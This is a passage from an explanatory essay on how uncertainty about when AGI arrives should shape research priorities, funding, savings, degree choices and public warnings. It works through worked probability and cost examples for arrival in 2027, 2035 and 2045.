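| Mia's guess / Will's guess | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
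|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

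Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 is still the best year. If AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027, the future is worth 29% more by Mia's figures and 54% more by Will's.

These differences can change what someone should work on. A researcher might be able to lower the risk of a takeover by 1.4 percentage points if AI arrived in 2027, but by only one point if it arrived in 2035. If the two dates are equally likely, preparing for 2027 is better on Mia's figures, where the reduction in 2027 must be more than 1.29 times as large, but not on Will's, where it must be more than 1.54 times as large. If the researcher thinks 2027 is three times as likely, preparing for 2027 is better on both sets of figures.

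Forethought's advice also depends on what people can contribute. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably concentrate on early dates, when there would be no time to train others. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. People who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, should tentatively plan for dates such as 2045. Their work is useless if AI takes over, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later.

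The numbers are weak. Mia calls several of hers "illegible guesses", and she and Will both say they might easily have reached a different ranking on another day. The low values for 2045 depend mainly on their expectation that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence by then. Someone who doubts this, or doubts that such influence would be so much worse than American control, has little reason to prefer 2035 to 2045.

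Still, the note shows that a higher risk of takeover in the early case is not enough to decide whether to prepare for an early arrival. The estimated value of the future differs between arrival dates by less than a factor of two. Forecasters' probabilities for an arrival in 2027 differ by more than that, so for many people the forecast will matter more than the leverage.

### Plans that survive both dates

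Mowshowitz proposes a simpler test. A plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it assumes AGI will arrive in 2027 and has no fallback.

Imagine a small safety organisation with $6 million in the bank that normally spends $2 million a year. If it carries on as usual and AGI arrives at the end of 2027, it may have $4 million left that it can no longer use. If it spends everything in 2027 and AGI doesn't arrive, it has to dismiss its staff. It could instead spend $3.5 million in 2027, which would leave enough for another 15 months at the old rate. This would let it do more before an early arrival and keep operating if AGI came later, but it would give up $2.5 million of work in a year that might turn out to be decisive.

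*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), an essay of personal advice written with help from an AI model, recommends taking only steps that would be worthwhile even if nothing transformative happens for 15 years. This is stricter than Mowshowitz's test, which applies to the plan as a whole and so allows a risky bet on 2027 if there is something to fall back on. The essay's test rules out such a bet, which makes it safer for someone with few reserves, but a government that followed it would refuse to build anything useful only in an emergency.

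Some early work is also still useful if AGI arrives later. Forethought points out that researchers who prepare for 2027 can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. But a student programme that produces its first experts in 2032 can do almost nothing to help if AGI arrives in 2027.

There may be no adequate plan for the earliest dates. Mowshowitz has not seen one that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and he concludes that people need more time. Someone who agrees with him might do better to campaign for a delay than to perfect a plan for 2027, even though no campaigner can expect to bring about a delay alone.

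### Study, work, savings and attention

The case for preparing early is weaker for most individuals than for governments. A government can test dangerous models, but an individual can do little to protect herself from an AI takeover. If AGI goes well, it may make her rich enough not to miss the money she spent on a degree or a pension. She will need the degree and the pension most if ordinary life continues for another 20 years. The main exception is if she loses her job to AGI without becoming any richer.

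Much of the published advice is about that possibility. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends building large savings because he expects wages to collapse. He also suggests getting to know well-informed people, following trends in AI and becoming a citizen of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI. He discussed skills, resilience and "information hygiene" in a 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*.

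Others see less reason to save. Some people in the online discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggest crossing things off a bucket list while there is still time. One participant thinks that savings are more valuable to someone who expects to lose their job to AI, but that being able to change direction quickly is probably more valuable still. A computer science student plans to invest in companies developing AGI because their shares should rise if AI takes programmers' jobs.

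The student's hedge works only if those companies keep the profits from automation. Forethought thinks that longer timelines make it more likely that investment in AI collapses or that new companies overtake today's leaders. A programmer who had invested in today's leaders could then lose much of the money and, if the collapse spread to the rest of the industry, their job as well. Todd suggests long-term debt at a fixed rate, which becomes easier to repay if an AI boom raises incomes and prices, but someone who loses their job still has to make the repayments.

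*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* recommends keeping ordinary foundations such as savings, health and a career, while choosing shorter qualifications and jobs that leave other options open. It also advises people to use AI heavily but do the hardest parts of their work themselves. The essay reports that doctors who routinely used AI during endoscopies performed measurably worse when they no longer had it. A junior employee who lets AI make every decision is preparing for a world in which nobody needs the skill, and could similarly struggle if employers still need it.

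The easiest steps to recommend are those that a person can undo. The table compares some common suggestions.

| Step | If AGI arrives early | If it arrives late | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn where AI is reliable and where it isn't | Useful | Useful | Nothing to undo |
| Save enough for a year without work | Useful if wages fall | Useful in any emergency | Yes |
| Apply now for a job planned for later | Saves time | Usually costs only a rejection | Yes |
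| Stop paying into a pension for five years | More money to enjoy now | A smaller pension | Partly |
| Leave a profession that requires a licence | May lose little | May lose decades of higher pay | With difficulty |
| Spend all savings | Enjoyable if money no longer matters, ruinous if only wages disappear | Poverty | Hardly |
| Postpone having children | Medicine may extend fertility | It may be too late | Not always |

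Even the partly reversible steps can be expensive. A 30-year-old who normally puts $6,000 a year into a pension and stops for five years has $30,000 more to spend. If the investments would have earned 5% a year above inflation, she will have about $143,000 less when she retires at 65. She can make up the difference later, but only with much larger payments. That may be a reasonable price for time with elderly parents, who won't be alive in 20 years whatever happens with AI, but it is harder to justify if the only reason is a forecast.

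The general rule applies to individuals too, but *C* should be the cost that remains after the person has undone whatever she can. If she takes a year's leave to work on AI safety and then returns to her job, she may lose a year's pay. If she resigns instead and can't get back into the profession, she may lose 20 years of higher pay, so she should want much better evidence of an early date before resigning.

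### Should someone start a five-year degree?

The date matters a lot to someone considering a degree that runs from 2027 to 2032. If each year costs $50,000 in fees and lost pay, the degree costs $250,000. If graduates then earn $30,000 a year more than they otherwise would, then ignoring interest and tax, the degree pays for itself after a little more than eight years of work, in late 2040.

The date that matters for this purpose is when AI removes the graduate's pay advantage. That could happen before AGI arrives, if AI learns one profession before the rest, or long after, if the law still requires a human professional to sign the work.

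| When the pay advantage disappears | Result if the student finishes regardless | Result if the student can leave after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2029, after two years of study | −$250,000 | −$100,000 |
| 2035, three years after graduation | −$160,000 | −$160,000 |
| 2047, fifteen years after graduation | +$200,000 | +$200,000 |

A student who is willing to leave her degree early loses the most if AI removes the degree's pay advantage neither soon nor decades from now, but in between. If this happens in 2029, she has lost only two years. If it happens in 2035, she has paid for the whole degree and had just three years of higher pay. A student who considers only "soon" and "decades away" can easily overlook this case.

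A student who gives the early and middle dates a 20% chance each, and the late one 60%, should expect to gain if she is free to leave:

0.2 × (−100,000) + 0.2 × (−160,000) + 0.6 × 200,000 = $68,000

If she is sure to finish whatever happens, the expected gain falls to $38,000. If she instead gives the early date 40% and the others 30% each, she should expect to lose $28,000 even if she is free to leave. Two sensible people who believe different forecasts could therefore make opposite choices.

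The early loss may be smaller than the table suggests. If AI has also taken the jobs available to people without degrees, a student who stays at university after 2029 gives up little pay. People also study because they enjoy it or want to understand something, and they would still have those reasons after AGI. But a student who borrowed to pay for university would still owe the money.

Before giving up the degree, she could look for a version that is easier to leave, such as one that awards a usable qualification after two years or lets students take a break. This would protect her in the 2029 case but not the 2035 one. To be protected in both, she would need a shorter course, which is why *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* recommends cutting the time it takes to qualify.

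### When the alarm is false

Even good forecasters change their dates too often for anyone to rearrange their life around each one. Someone who resigned in April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028, might have set aside enough savings for three years. By January 2026, his median was December 2030, more than two and a half years after the money would run out. He has since moved it earlier, but someone who had already taken a lower-paid job would not get the old one back.

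People can also lose their peace of mind. Worry may lead someone to prepare, but it doesn't change the date. In the introduction to an interview recorded in May (80,000 Hours, 2026), Qureshi reports that Todd considers pure excitement about AI "very off base" but doesn't think despair helps either. He advises people to ask what they can do. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* recommends Todd's and Mowshowitz's guides, and adds that one of the best things a person can do is help improve humanity's situation.

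Most people don't need to follow every new forecast. They could decide in advance what would change their plans and check for it once or twice a year. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* gives two signs to watch for. AGI would seem closer if a model completed a multi-week software project in unfamiliar code with people correcting fewer than 5% of its steps, and further away if AI agents from several companies made no progress on real tasks for more than a year. Neither sign shows when a particular person will lose a job, so changes in hiring in that person's own field may be a better guide.

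People who warn others that advanced AI may arrive early risk their credibility as well as their own plans. Two White House advisers dismissed the warnings about AI because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing. Even if a forecaster is correct to give a 30% chance of arrival by some date, there is a 70% chance that advanced AI won't have arrived by then, and many listeners will remember only that the warning didn't come true.

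A loud warning can therefore do more harm than good. Say there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives early, and a 40% chance that a government acts in time if someone warns it. If AGI comes late, campaigners can warn the government again, but a false alarm has halved the chance that it will listen. The overall chance that it acts in time is

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%

If the campaigners had said nothing until the later date, it would have been 28%, because the government would still have trusted them.

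The result changes if campaigners are honest about the odds in their first warning. If they tell the government that AGI will probably not arrive early but that a 30% chance is too high to ignore, a few years without AGI will not prove them wrong. If the chance that the government listens next time then falls only from 40% to 35%, the overall chance that it acts in time rises to 36.5%. The government may be less likely to act on a modest first warning, but as long as the chance that it does is above about 12%, the warning is still better than silence.
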